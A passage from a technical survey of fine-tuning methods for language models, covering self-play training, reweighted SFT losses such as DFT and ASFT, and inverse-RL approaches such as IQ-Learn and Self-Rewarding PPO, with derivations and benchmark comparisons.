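The target is 1/c for demonstrations and −1/c for self-generated answers. Going past either target raises the loss, unlike in SPIN. The last term, averaged over both kinds of answer, keeps the new policy close to the previous one.

At the published settings, the bound on the reward hardly restricts the policy. With c = 2 the targets are ±0.5, and with β = 0.001 a reward of 0.5 requires a log-ratio of 500. Any tighter restriction has to come from the last term, which the paper writes in two ways. The version printed above, with ζ = 0.001, lowers the best log-ratio for a demonstration to about 1. The version in the paper's general formula contains β · log(π_θ/π_t) and leaves the best log-ratio near 500. Removing the term lowered the scores of Qwen3-4B by 1.9 points on HellaSwag and by less than half a point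 on the other three benchmarks.

SPIF's gradient norm stayed between about 10¹ and 10², whereas SPIN's fell from 10⁴ to 10⁻⁴. SPIN's started higher largely because, at equal rewards, SPIN gives a demonstration 100 times as much weight in the gradient (β/2, or 0.05 at the recommended settings, compared with β/c, or 0.0005, in SPIF). The optimisers used for both methods remove most of this effect by dividing each gradient by a running estimate of its size. The later difference is more informative. SPIF's gradient did not collapse because its squared loss keeps the gradient substantial until an answer nears its target, so training continues throughout the round.

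The earlier comparison of SPIN with SFT came from this paper's experiments, in which the researchers also reran SPACE as a baseline. Each score below is an average over the same four benchmarks (ARC, MMLU, HellaSwag and Winogrande), each measured over five random seeds.

| Model | Start | SPIN, round 3 | SPACE, round 3 | SPIF, round 1 | SPIF, round 2 | SPIF, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
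| Qwen3-4B | 63.2 | 64.8 | 65.7 | 65.6 | 66.3 | **66.7** |
| Mistral-7B | 63.2 | 64.5 | 64.8 | 64.4 | 65.1 | **65.5** |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.9 | 73.4 | 73.6 | 73.4 | 73.8 | **74.0** |

SPIF had the highest average score on every model, beating SPACE by 0.4 to 1.0 points. On GSM8K, SPIF reached 88.55% with Qwen3-4B, compared with 87.24% for SPACE and 86.31% for SPIN. Setting c to 0.5 or 8 gave worse results than c = 2. In a longer run on Qwen3-4B, SPIF's scores levelled off after round 3 and stayed roughly flat through round 6.

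SPACE's lead over SPIN is much smaller in the rerun than in the 2025 paper. On Mistral-7B after three rounds, SPACE led by 5.3 points on GSM8K and 1.1 points on the average of the same four benchmarks in the paper, compared with 0.4 and 0.3 points in the rerun. Unlike the paper, the rerun started from a version of Mistral-7B that already followed instructions, which may have left less for SPACE to improve. SPIN also showed little sign of deterioration in the rerun. Its average rose in every round on the two smaller models and fell by 0.1 points in the third round on Qwen3-14B.

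## Can fine-tuning on demonstrations be improved without generating new text?

Self-play methods have to generate a batch of answers before each round. It takes less compute to keep the fixed dataset and change only how much each token counts in the SFT loss. Most methods that do this are based on the argument that SFT is already a form of reinforcement learning, but with a badly chosen reward.

### SFT as a policy gradient

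Reinforcement learning samples answers from the policy and raises the log-probability of each in proportion to its reward. The average update is the policy gradient:

E[r(x, y) · ∇log π_θ(y|x)], with y drawn from π_θ

SFT samples nothing, but Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, rewrite its update for a demonstration y* as an average over the model's own answers:

∇log π_θ(y*|x) = E[(1[y = y*] / π_θ(y|x)) · ∇log π_θ(y|x)], with y drawn from π_θ

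Here 1[y = y*] is 1 if the answer is the demonstration and 0 otherwise. The right-hand side is a policy gradient in which the reward is 1/π_θ(y*|x) for the demonstration and 0 for every other answer. A demonstration with probability 0.5 gets a reward of 2, and one with probability 0.01 gets a reward of 100.

Wu and colleagues blame this inverse weighting for unstable training and overfitting. The large weights can make training look more unstable than it is, because a model would sample the second demonstration only once in 100 attempts. Its reward of 100 therefore contributes 1 on average, and SFT computes that average without sampling. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) gives the gradient with respect to the logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. For a demonstrated token with probability p, SFT pushes the logit up by 1 − p, which never exceeds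 1. The push is still largest for the least probable tokens, and the methods below differ in how they treat those tokens.

### A lower bound on the reward

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, reach a similar view by another route. Suppose a reference policy π_ref wrote many answers and a curator kept only the good ones. Let R be 1 for an answer the curator would keep and 0 for any other. The expected reward of a new policy is then

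J(θ) = E[(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) · R(x, y)], with y drawn from π_ref

For any positive number u, u ≥ 1 + log u. Applying this to the ratio of the two policies gives

J(θ) ≥ E[R(x, y) · log π_θ(y|x)] + constant

The first term on the right is the SFT objective on the curated answers, up to a constant factor, so SFT maximises a lower bound on the reward. The bound is exact when the two policies agree. If the new policy makes an answer five times as likely, the true ratio is 5, but the bound replaces it with 1 + log 5, or about 2.6.

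To tighten the bound, Qin and Springenberg introduce a freely chosen distribution q and apply the same inequality to π_θ/q. This weights each curated answer by q/π_ref in the SFT loss. If q is a frozen copy of the current policy, the gradient of the new bound equals the true policy gradient. The resulting method is importance-weighted SFT (iw-SFT), in which an answer that has become twice as likely since training began counts twice as much.

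These weights can become extreme. If the probability of each token in a 300-token answer rises by 1%, the weight of the whole answer rises almost twentyfold. Qin and Springenberg therefore keep q close to π_ref. The version that *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses as a baseline computes a weight for each token and clips it to between 0.2 and 1.8. The method needs π_ref in memory. If π_ref's probabilities are unavailable, Qin and Springenberg first approximate it by running ordinary SFT on the full dataset.

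The argument depends on the curator having rejected some answers. If every answer that π_ref can write earns 1, then J equals 1 for every policy restricted to those answers, leaving nothing to maximise. The argument therefore suits filtered data better than ordinary demonstrations. On curated reasoning data, Qin and Springenberg report 66.7% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and 64.1% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Both scores are higher than SFT achieves on the same data.

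### Dynamic fine-tuning

Wu and colleagues remove the inverse weighting by multiplying it away. Their dynamic fine-tuning (DFT) scales each token's loss by the token's current probability:

L_DFT(θ) = −E[Σ_t sg(π_θ(y_t|x, y_<t)) · log π_θ(y_t|x, y_<t)]

where y_<t is the demonstration up to that token, and sg tells the optimiser to treat the weight as a constant. Since p · ∇log p = ∇p, DFT raises the probability of each token instead of its log-probability. Multiplying SFT's push of 1 − p by p gives DFT's push on the logit:

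| Current probability of the token | SFT loss | DFT loss | SFT push | DFT push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.046 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.095 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

With SFT, the gradient on the logit of the token with probability 0.01 is about ten times as large as for the token with probability 0.9. With DFT, it is about a ninth as large as for the 0.9 token, and training concentrates on tokens to which the model already gives substantial probability.

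The derivation concerns whole answers, but the method works only when the weights are applied to individual tokens. An answer of 300 tokens, each with probability 0.8, has a total probability of about 10^(−29), so weighting by that number nearly stops training. When Wu and colleagues weighted whole answers this way on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks went from 15.92% to 15.75%. Token weights raised it to 31.58%. The token-level version rewards the model for matching the demonstrator's next token after the demonstrator's own text, so its update is not the policy gradient for a complete answer.

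The reinforcement-learning view also doesn't determine the right weight. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) starts from the same view of SFT but subtracts a baseline, a standard way to reduce noise in policy gradients. Its baseline is the model's current probability of success on the question, so questions the model already answers well get less weight. DFT, by contrast, gives more weight to tokens the model already predicts well.

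### What DFT does to varied answers

Suppose demonstrators answer a question with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, and the model gives A with probability p. SFT maximises 0.6 log p + 0.4 log(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.6. DFT maximises the expected probability of the demonstration:

0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p

This keeps rising until p = 1, so the optimal policy always gives A. But forward and reverse KL are both lowest at a 60 to 40 split.

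Such a collapse is useful if A is the correct solution to a mathematics problem and B is a common mistake. A model that matches the data is right 60% of the time, while one that always gives A is right every time. The collapse is harmful if A and B are two good openings for a story, or if a developer wants the model to express uncertainty in the same proportions as the demonstrators. DFT also favours the more common answer regardless of quality, so it makes the model less accurate if the majority is wrong.

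The model's initial probabilities also matter. If it starts out giving A only 1% of the time, SFT's average push towards A is 0.6 − 0.01 = 0.59, while DFT's is 0.2 · 0.01 · 0.99, or about 0.002. The optimum is still at A, but DFT may make almost no progress towards it in a normal training run.

Wu and colleagues observed a similar split. SFT raised the probabilities of the training tokens broadly, whereas DFT pushed many of them towards either very high or very low values. The lowest group was mostly punctuation and words such as "the" and "let". In mathematics, losing the demonstrator's choice of connecting words does little harm.

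### The gains in mathematics

In their main experiment, Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 worked solutions from NuminaMath-CoT. The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks and includes their own runs of iw-SFT.

| Model | Before training | SFT | iw-SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.19 | 3.24 | 2.26 | **4.65** |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 6.33 | 6.87 | **11.02** |
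| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.64 | 9.82 | 14.81 | **18.15** |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.92 | 18.01 | 30.28 | **31.58** |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.25 | 23.62 | **39.60** | 37.15 |

DFT beat SFT on every model. A second run on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 30.67%, which leaves almost no gap between DFT and iw-SFT on that model. Li and colleagues maximise the token probability directly, which gives the same gradient as DFT. They found gains of 4 to 16 points over SFT on four of these models.

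They also tested a simpler change that keeps the ordinary SFT loss but skips every token whose probability is below 0.2. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this scored 38.16%, compared with 36.51% for DFT and 22.67% for SFT. On the other three models, it scored within a percentage point of DFT. Most of DFT's benefit in mathematics therefore seems to come from ignoring unlikely tokens rather than from how it weights the rest.

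Better data achieves some of the same effect. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 45,000 longer solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Other researchers had already filtered out the incorrect ones. SFT on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached 29.16%, close to DFT's score on the original data, although it also trained for three epochs instead of one. DFT still helped on the new data, reaching 38.19%.

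The size of the advantage depends heavily on the evaluation. Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *GFT*, trained the same Qwen models on NuminaMath and used SFT and DFT as baselines. Averaged over six benchmarks, DFT led SFT by about 3 points on both models, compared with more than 13 in the original experiments. The papers share AMC23, a set of competition problems, on which Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored as follows:

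| Evaluation | Before training | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 19.38 | 18.75 | 38.13 |
| Gan and colleagues | 30.16 | 31.25 | 36.40 |

DFT scores about the same in both, while the untrained and SFT models do much better in the second. Wu and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 1, which picks tokens according to the model's probabilities and so sometimes picks unlikely ones. This setting favours DFT, which has already removed many of those unlikely choices. Different prompts could also explain the gap. Choosing the most likely token at every step would show how much of DFT's gain comes from better mathematics and how much from greater confidence.

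### Tasks the model does not already know

Wu and colleagues found that DFT lowered accuracy on Natural Questions, which tests factual knowledge with real users' queries, from 31.24% to 30.14%, while SFT raised it to 36.62%. They suggest that DFT reinforces the model's existing predictions, including its mistakes.

Li and colleagues turned this into a broader test covering seven domains. They measured the average probability that a model gives to the training tokens before any fine-tuning, and compared the two objectives where it was high, middling and low:

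| Task and model | Average token probability before training | SFT | DFT objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 22.67 | **36.51** |
| Medicine, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.53 | **47.23** | 45.89 |
| Lettering puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.07 | **35.20** | 0.00 |

The medical scores were close on all four models tested. The puzzles, which use large letters drawn with keyboard characters, were almost entirely new to the models. DFT produced no exact answers on them, though SFT reached only about 1% on three of the four models. SFT also did better on instructions in languages with little training data, while DFT did better on programming.

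Model size also affects how SFT and DFT compare within a single task. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on the same general instructions and compared their answers directly. The SFT model's answers won at 3 billion parameters, and the DFT model's won at 14 billion. In mathematics, DFT's advantage grew between 3 billion and 32 billion parameters.

The results on code fit this pattern. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a specialist programming model, on 10,000 UltraFeedback answers. Its HumanEval score fell from 62.2% to 54.9% with SFT and rose to 67.7% with DFT. In *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) trained the older LLaMA-2-7B on 10,000 programming examples. Its average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 20.3% to 26.4% with SFT and fell slightly to 19.8% with DFT.

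Before choosing a loss, developers can run the model once over the demonstrations and measure the average probability it assigns to their tokens. Li and colleagues recommend this, but warn that a model can assign high probabilities without being capable.

### An anchor against drift

Zhu and colleagues attribute DFT's failures to drift. Demonstrations that are already likely get more weight, which makes them more likely still, so training concentrates on a shrinking part of the dataset. In their medical experiments, DFT moved the model much further from its starting point than the other methods did. Their remedy, anchored supervised fine-tuning (ASFT), adds a penalty:

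L_ASFT(θ) = L_DFT(θ) + λ · E[KL(π_base‖π_θ)]

where π_base is the frozen starting model and λ is 0.05 in the main experiments. The penalty compares the two models' next-token probabilities at each position in the demonstrations, so ASFT still generates no text. Zhu and colleagues found that this forward KL worked better than reverse KL.

The anchor reduces DFT's collapse but doesn't eliminate it. If the starting model gives A and B equal probability in the 60-to-40 example, the optimum at λ = 0.05 gives A a probability of about 89%. A larger λ moves this probability towards the starting model's 50%, not specifically towards the demonstrators' 60%.

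Zhu and colleagues also claim that DFT gives a tighter lower bound than SFT whenever the policy assigns different probabilities to different demonstrations. But they omit the constant terms from the bounds, and the claim can fail when those terms are included. For example, if the reference and current policies both give one rewarded answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, the true expected reward and SFT's bound are both 1, but DFT's bound is about 0.98.

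The medical results below are average accuracies for LLaMA-2-7B, which scored 31.38% before training. "SFT with KL" adds an anchor to ordinary SFT.

| Training examples | SFT | SFT with KL | DFT | ASFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 33.37 | 30.95 | 29.19 | **42.03** |
| 30,000 | 36.02 | 31.33 | 33.14 | **42.01** |
| 100,000 | 35.71 | 31.85 | 38.06 | **39.98** |

ASFT scored highest at every dataset size, but drift does not fully explain the pattern. DFT improved with more data and overtook SFT at 100,000 examples, even though longer training gives it more opportunity to drift. With 10,000 examples, DFT and the anchor each left the model below its starting score when used alone, but together they raised the score by more than 10 points. The starting score is not far above the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, so some of that gain may come from learning the test format.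 The paper also reports a second average of 25.97% for DFT at 10,000 examples.

On mathematics with Qwen2.5-7B and 100,000 examples, ASFT averaged 30.50%, DFT 26.04% and SFT 19.15%. On code, ASFT's lead over SFT was only 0.6 points. ASFT did less well in reruns by Gan and colleagues. On the same six-benchmark average, it beat SFT by about 5 points with Qwen2.5-Math-7B but lost by about 3 with the 1.5B version and with DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct.

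ASFT keeps the frozen model in memory, which raised its memory requirement on LLaMA-2-7B from 39 to 88 gigabytes, and it took 24% longer to train than SFT. DFT needed no more memory or time than SFT. A version of ASFT that trains only a small set of added weights needed 41 gigabytes, because switching those weights off recovers the starting model without storing a second copy. This version's medical average was 39.45%.

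### Why GFT belongs with the sampling methods

Group fine-tuning (GFT), the method that Gan and colleagues propose, starts from the same policy-gradient view but needs more than demonstrations. For each prompt, it collects eight answers, consisting of one demonstration, three answers from a larger teacher model and four samples from the model in training. A rule-based reward scores them, and each answer gets the weight

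A(y) = (R(y) − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Answers that score above the group's average become more likely, and those below it become less likely. With the demonstration alone, its reward would equal the average, A would be zero and the model would learn nothing.

GFT is therefore closer to reinforcement learning from sampled answers than to reweighted SFT. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, it averaged 54.9% on the six benchmarks, compared with 49.7% for DFT and 46.8% for SFT, but DFT and SFT learned without a reward or the model's own samples. Gan and colleagues trained DFT and SFT on 100,000 examples each, and GFT on 10,000 prompts with eight answers each, or 80,000 answers. A variant of GFT without the teacher's answers still beat DFT on all six benchmarks, so the teacher was not the main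 source of the gain on this model.

One component of GFT could work on demonstrations alone. It applies DFT's weight only to tokens whose probability is below a threshold, which reduces their influence on training and leaves the rest of the SFT loss unchanged.

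## Can a reward be recovered from demonstrations without a discriminator?

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a better reward than the one implicit in SFT. It starts with behaviour and finds a reward that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and finds the behaviour that maximises it. Such a reward could score answers that no demonstrator wrote, including answers to new prompts.

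Many rewards explain the same behaviour. If every answer earns zero, for example, all policies are equally good, including the demonstrators'. Researchers therefore look for a reward under which the demonstrators do well and every other policy does worse:

max over r, min over π: E_data[r] − E_π[r] − H(π) − ψ(r)

H(π) is the entropy of the policy and ψ is a penalty on extreme rewards. Solving the inner problem requires a complete reinforcement learning run for each candidate reward. The alternating algorithm that Zeng and colleagues present is easier to run, but it brings back the adversarial game, with a reward network as the discriminator.

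### One function for the reward and the policy

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, removed the alternation by learning a single Q-function. Q(s, a) is the total reward, with an entropy bonus, that a policy can expect if it takes action a in situation s and acts optimally afterwards. For a language model, s is the prompt plus the text so far, and a is the next token. Q determines three other quantities:

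V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s, a)

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′), where s′ is the text with the new token added

(Garg and colleagues multiply V(s′) by a discount factor γ. Since an answer has a definite end, γ can be 1.)

A language model already has this structure. Its logits can serve as Q, and applying softmax to them gives π. V is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits. If there are two possible tokens, with logits 2 and 0, then V is 2.13 and the first token has a probability of 0.88. If V is 1.5 after that token, the token's reward is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5.

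The policy computed from Q is always the best one for the reward computed from Q, so there is no inner problem left to solve. Sampling is unnecessary too. The definition of π gives Q − log π = V, so each token adds V(s_t) − V(s_{t+1}) to the policy's total of reward and entropy. These differences cancel along an answer and leave V(x), the value at the prompt. The objective becomes

max over Q: E_data[Σ_t φ(r_t)] − E[V(x)]

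where φ combines the reward with its penalty. A squared penalty, for example, gives φ(r) = r − αr².

Garg and colleagues prove that this objective is concave in Q and has a single maximum. The proof treats Q as a table of free numbers, so it does not carry over to the weights of a neural network. They tested the method, IQ-Learn, on control tasks and video games. On Atari games, it outperformed earlier methods by a factor of three to seven with a third as many game steps.

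### Maximum likelihood plus a penalty

Replacing Q with log π + V gives another expression for the reward of a token:

r_t = log π(y_t|s_t) + V(s_t) − V(s_{t+1})

If V is zero after the last token, the rewards of an answer add up to log π(y|x) + V(x). With the squared penalty, V(x) cancels from the objective, and training minimises

−E_data[log π(y|x)] + α · E_data[Σ_t r_t²]

The first term is the SFT loss. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) derived this form in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, with a discount factor and a weight λ on the second term. They call the second term temporal-difference regularisation because it compares V at successive positions. Both terms can be computed from demonstrations alone, so the method belongs to the fixed-dataset regime.

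The penalty is zero when V at each position equals minus the log-probability of the rest of the demonstration. The model therefore has to predict how improbable the remaining text will be, and the overall level of its logits encodes this prediction. SFT does not constrain that level, because adding the same number to every logit at a position does not change the probabilities.

With one demonstration per prompt, a flexible enough network could make the penalty zero for any policy, so the optimum would be the same as for SFT. For example, if a demonstration has two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.8, setting V to 0.92 at the start, 0.22 after the first token and 0 at the end makes both rewards zero. The penalty can affect the policy only because the same weights produce V and the probabilities, or because several demonstrations share a prompt. Wulfmeier and colleagues say that the method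 optimises each token for its effect on the whole sequence. The loss does not enforce this directly, though learning to predict the rest of an answer may help the model choose better tokens.

They tested the method on T5 and PaLM 2 models. The T5 models, with 250 million to 3 billion parameters, learned to summarise news articles (XSUM) and solve GSM8K problems. A small PaLM 2 model learned to solve GSM8K problems, summarise online posts (TLDR) and translate English into German (WMT22, with 285 million examples). They measured diversity with Self-BLEU, which rises as a model's answers become more alike.

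On T5, Wulfmeier and colleagues found small gains in quality over SFT, most clearly in mathematics, and larger gains in diversity. Adding an entropy bonus to SFT was a poor substitute because accuracy fell sharply as the bonus increased. On PaLM 2, IQ-Learn scored higher than SFT on all three tasks at low sampling temperatures. Where accuracy was lower, SFT sometimes offered the better combination of quality and diversity. The researchers did not test whether the extra diversity helps in later training on human preferences.

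They also tried an online version that mixes the model's own samples into the training data. For the smallest T5 model on GSM8K, this hardly improved accuracy but made the answers considerably more diverse. Their explanation for the small gain in accuracy is that a language model cannot delete a wrong token, so fresh samples give it little chance to learn how to recover from mistakes. Sampling was also expensive, as their timings in milliseconds show:

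| | T5-base | T5-large | T5-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT update | 189 | 422 | 1,031 |
| IQ-Learn update | 196 | 606 | 1,355 |
| Sampling one batch | 443 | 1,345 | 1,823 |

An IQ-Learn update took 4% to 44% longer than an SFT update. The IQ-Learn batches were larger because they had room for online samples, so the offline version's overhead may be smaller. Sampling more than doubled the time per step.

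The recovered rewards carried some information about quality. Wulfmeier and colleagues summed the token rewards of each sampled answer and computed the rank correlation with standard metrics. The correlation was 0.64 with ROUGE-1 (word overlap with a reference summary) on TLDR, 0.43 with translation quality, and 0.17 with accuracy on GSM8K. For SFT, all the correlations were between -0.05 and 0.05. These rewards came from the online version, with 10% online samples, which the researchers found necessary for consistent correlations. The offline version improved the policy, but the evidence for a useful reward depends on online sampling.

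### Does SFT learn a reward for every token?

Without the penalty, the IQ-Learn objective is just E_data[log π(y|x)]. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) use this in *Beyond Imitation* to prove that SFT is a special case of inverse Q-learning, with γ = 1 and φ(r) = r. They conclude that SFT learns a dense (per-token) reward as well as a policy.

The equivalence is correct, but it does not identify the token rewards. SFT trains log π and leaves V free, and each choice of V gives different token rewards for the same policy. Only the total reward for an answer is fixed, up to a constant for each prompt. For example, one choice of V rewards each token with its own log-probability, while another gives the whole total to the last token and zero to the rest. This may explain why the SFT rewards in Wulfmeier and colleagues' test had almost no correlation with quality, since they depended on logit levels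 that SFT never trains.

Li and colleagues omit V and use log π_SFT as the reward of each token. Changing V changes the reward but not which policy is best, so this choice is valid but not unique.

They also prove that the error in the recovered reward is at most a constant times the error in the policy, and use this to argue that the reward is reliable. But the proof needs a strongly convex penalty ψ, such as a squared penalty, and the equivalence with SFT holds only without one, so the two results cannot apply to the same objective. The proof also takes the correct reward to be the one that minimises ψ, and a squared penalty is minimised when the reward is zero for every token.

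### Dense-Path REINFORCE

Li and colleagues put the reward to use in Dense-Path REINFORCE, which builds on REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm. The method has four steps:

1. Run SFT on the demonstrations, keeping the final model π_SFT and a checkpoint π_half from halfway through training.
2. Sample answers from the current policy, which starts as a copy of π_SFT.
3. Give each token the reward log π_SFT − log π_half, and credit it with the sum of its own reward and those of all later tokens.
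4. Update the policy and return to step 2.

Log-probabilities are never positive, so if the reward were log π_SFT alone, every extra token would lower the total and the policy would learn to stop early. Subtracting log π_half, the log-probability under the checkpoint from halfway through SFT, removes most of this bias. The reward then measures what the second half of SFT made more likely.

In one example, a worker earns $10 an hour and 1.2 times that rate for overtime. Li and colleagues altered a correct solution so that it multiplied the overtime hours by 2.2. The first digit of the wrong number received a low reward, while most other tokens kept roughly the rewards they had in the correct solution.

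For the main experiment, they trained four pretrained models on 100,000 examples from OpenOrca, a collection of answers written by language models, and used the same prompts for reinforcement learning. GPT-4o then compared each model's answers with those of the SFT model. The table averages the win rates on three sets of instructions (AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and LIMA), so 50 means no change from SFT.

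| Method | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 53.8 | 54.8 | 55.4 | 57.3 |
| GSIL | 58.6 | 55.2 | 56.0 | 59.4 |
| Same reward, given at the end of the answer | 59.7 | 54.8 | 47.9 | 62.7 |
| Dense-Path REINFORCE | **61.9** | **57.4** | **60.3** | **64.1** |
| Dense-Path REINFORCE without π_half | 47.4 | 45.7 | 42.5 | 49.2 |

Dense-Path REINFORCE had the highest average on every model and raised MT-Bench scores over SFT by 0.2 to 0.5 points. The last row is a problem for the theory, because the equivalence with inverse Q-learning supports log π_SFT as a reward, but training on that reward made all four models worse than SFT. The reward that worked includes a checkpoint that is not part of the equivalence. Li and colleagues chose it to correct for length and reduce noise, and found that checkpoints much earlier or later than halfway gave worse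 results.

They attribute the advantage over the end-of-answer version to better credit assignment, meaning that training can identify which tokens were good. But the two versions have the same expected gradient. The only difference is that the end-of-answer version also credits each token with the rewards before it. Those rewards depend only on text already written, so their contribution to the policy gradient averages to zero. Token rewards can make the updates less noisy, but they do not change the goal. The gap was between 1 and 3 points on three of the models. The 12-point gap on Mistral may mean that training with the end-of-answer reward was unstable there.

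### Which samples should train a reward model?

A reward can also come from an ordinary classifier, trained once and then frozen. In *InverseRLignment*, Sun and van der Schaar (2024) argue against the obvious training set, which uses demonstrations as positive examples and the model's own answers as negative ones. The demonstrators' wording and format usually differ from the model's, so the classifier can separate the two sets by these superficial features without learning which answers are better.

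They therefore leave the demonstrations out of the classifier's training data. The positive examples are answers from the model after SFT, and the negative examples are answers from the same model before SFT. Both versions share many habits of wording, so their answers differ mostly in what the model learned from the demonstrations. Training on answers from the SFT model also helps because the classifier will later have to rank such answers. But the reward leaves out anything in the demonstrations that the model failed to learn during SFT.

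GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations for two tasks based on Anthropic-HH prompts. GPT-2 learned from about 25,600 demonstrations to give harmless answers, and Gemma-2B learned from about 42,700 to give helpful ones. Sun and van der Schaar then used best-of-N sampling, in which the SFT model writes N answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Other public reward models, used as judges, gave higher scores to the answers picked by this classifier than to those picked by classifiers trained with demonstrations as positive examples.

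GPT-4 also compared the selected answers with those of two alternatives:

| Task | Compared with | Wins (%) | Ties (%) | Losses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | SFT model alone | 67.7 | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Harmless | Best-of-N with a reward model trained on human preferences | 42.2 | 35.1 | 22.7 |
| Helpful | SFT model alone | 93.2 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Helpful | Best-of-N with a reward model trained on human preferences | 31.8 | 29.8 | 38.3 |

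The reward model trained without preference labels won more often than the preference-based one on the harmless task and lost slightly more often on the helpful task. GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged the answers, so some of the gain over SFT may reflect a preference for answers that resemble its own.

Sun and van der Schaar build the classifier's training set once, by sampling from two frozen models. Best-of-N moves the remaining computation to inference, because each reply requires N samples.

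### Self-Rewarding PPO

The best score for Sun and van der Schaar's classifier is log(π_SFT/π_0), where π_0 is the model before SFT. Both probabilities are available, so the classifier is not strictly necessary. In *Self-Rewarding PPO*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) compute this log-ratio directly, with the pretrained model as π_0, and call it the coherent reward. They then train the SFT model on this reward with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits the size of each update.

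PPO samples new answers throughout training, so the method is not offline in the sense of learning from a fixed dataset. It also needs frozen copies of π_SFT and π_0, and a critic, a second trained network that predicts future reward. Because the reward can score any answer, the method can train on prompts without demonstrations, which SPIN cannot use.

Zhang and colleagues first gave each token its own log-ratio as a reward, and the answers kept getting longer. They found that nearly every token had a non-negative reward, so continuing gave more reward than stopping. Giving the whole log-ratio at the end of the answer solved the problem in their experiments. But the token rewards add up to that same log-ratio, so an answer's total reward is the same under both schemes, and the change must have helped by altering how PPO learns. Li and colleagues instead found that token rewards worked better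 than a reward at the end, so the choice seems to depend on the algorithm and the baseline.

In the first experiment, Zhang and colleagues ran SFT on about 326,000 examples from Tulu-v2, a mixed collection, and then PPO on prompts from UltraFeedback. In the second, the SFT data also included GPT-4 answers to 9,000 UltraFeedback prompts. AlpacaEval has two columns because its judge tends to favour long answers, and the length-controlled score corrects for this.

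| Model and SFT data | Training | IFEval | GSM8K | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, Tulu only | SFT | 42.45 | 46.47 | 8.95 | 4.60 |
| | Self-Rewarding PPO | **47.60** | **46.93** | **12.47** | **13.23** |
| Mistral-7B, Tulu and 9,000 answers | SFT | 46.40 | 35.18 | **22.63** | 16.21 |
| | Self-Rewarding PPO | **49.40** | **41.39** | 21.73 | **21.18** |
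| LLaMA-3-8B, Tulu and 9,000 answers | SFT | 31.53 | 47.31 | **19.72** | 14.29 |
| | Self-Rewarding PPO | **45.44** | **53.22** | 19.20 | **23.48** |

PPO improved instruction following in every case. The AlpacaEval results are less convincing. With the 9,000 extra answers, the raw win rate rose by 5 and 9 points while the length-controlled rate fell slightly, which suggests that the answers mainly became longer. Accuracy on GPQA with written-out reasoning fell from 25.67% to 18.30% for LLaMA-3-8B trained on Tulu alone.

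Longer SFT did not produce the same gains. For Mistral-7B trained on Tulu, training for three times as many epochs lowered the average score over four benchmarks from 29.96% to 24.22%, while Self-Rewarding PPO raised it to 32.43%. On LLaMA-3-8B, PPO with a public reward model trained on human preferences raised the IFEval score from 28.42% to 31.06%, while the coherent reward raised it to 41.49%.

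### What happens when the KL weight is one?

A reward computed from the SFT model contains nothing that the SFT model lacks, so it is not obvious why training on it should help. Suppose the policy maximises this reward minus a penalty for moving away from π_0:

max over π: E_π[log(π_SFT(y|x)/π_0(y|x))] − β · KL(π‖π_0)

The solution is proportional to π_0 · (π_SFT/π_0)^(1/β), as in the overshoot formula for GSIL. At β = 1, this equals π_SFT. Training starts from π_SFT, so the expected gradient is zero from the first step, and PPO would use a lot of compute to produce the same model.

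The gains in the experiments require a KL weight β below one, which makes the policy overshoot the SFT model. The experiments also use new prompts, which affect where the policy overshoots, and early stopping, which affects how far. At β = 1, new prompts make no difference because the identity holds for each prompt separately, and early stopping makes none because training has already reached its optimum.

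If the penalty instead measures distance from π_SFT, the solution is proportional to π_SFT · (π_SFT/π_0)^(1/β), which overshoots at every finite β. In the earlier three-answer example, the starting model chose answer 3 with probability 0.2 and the demonstrators chose it with probability 0.5. If SFT has matched the demonstrators exactly, the optimal probability of answer 3 is:

| KL weight β | Penalty relative to π_0 | Penalty relative to π_SFT |
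|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

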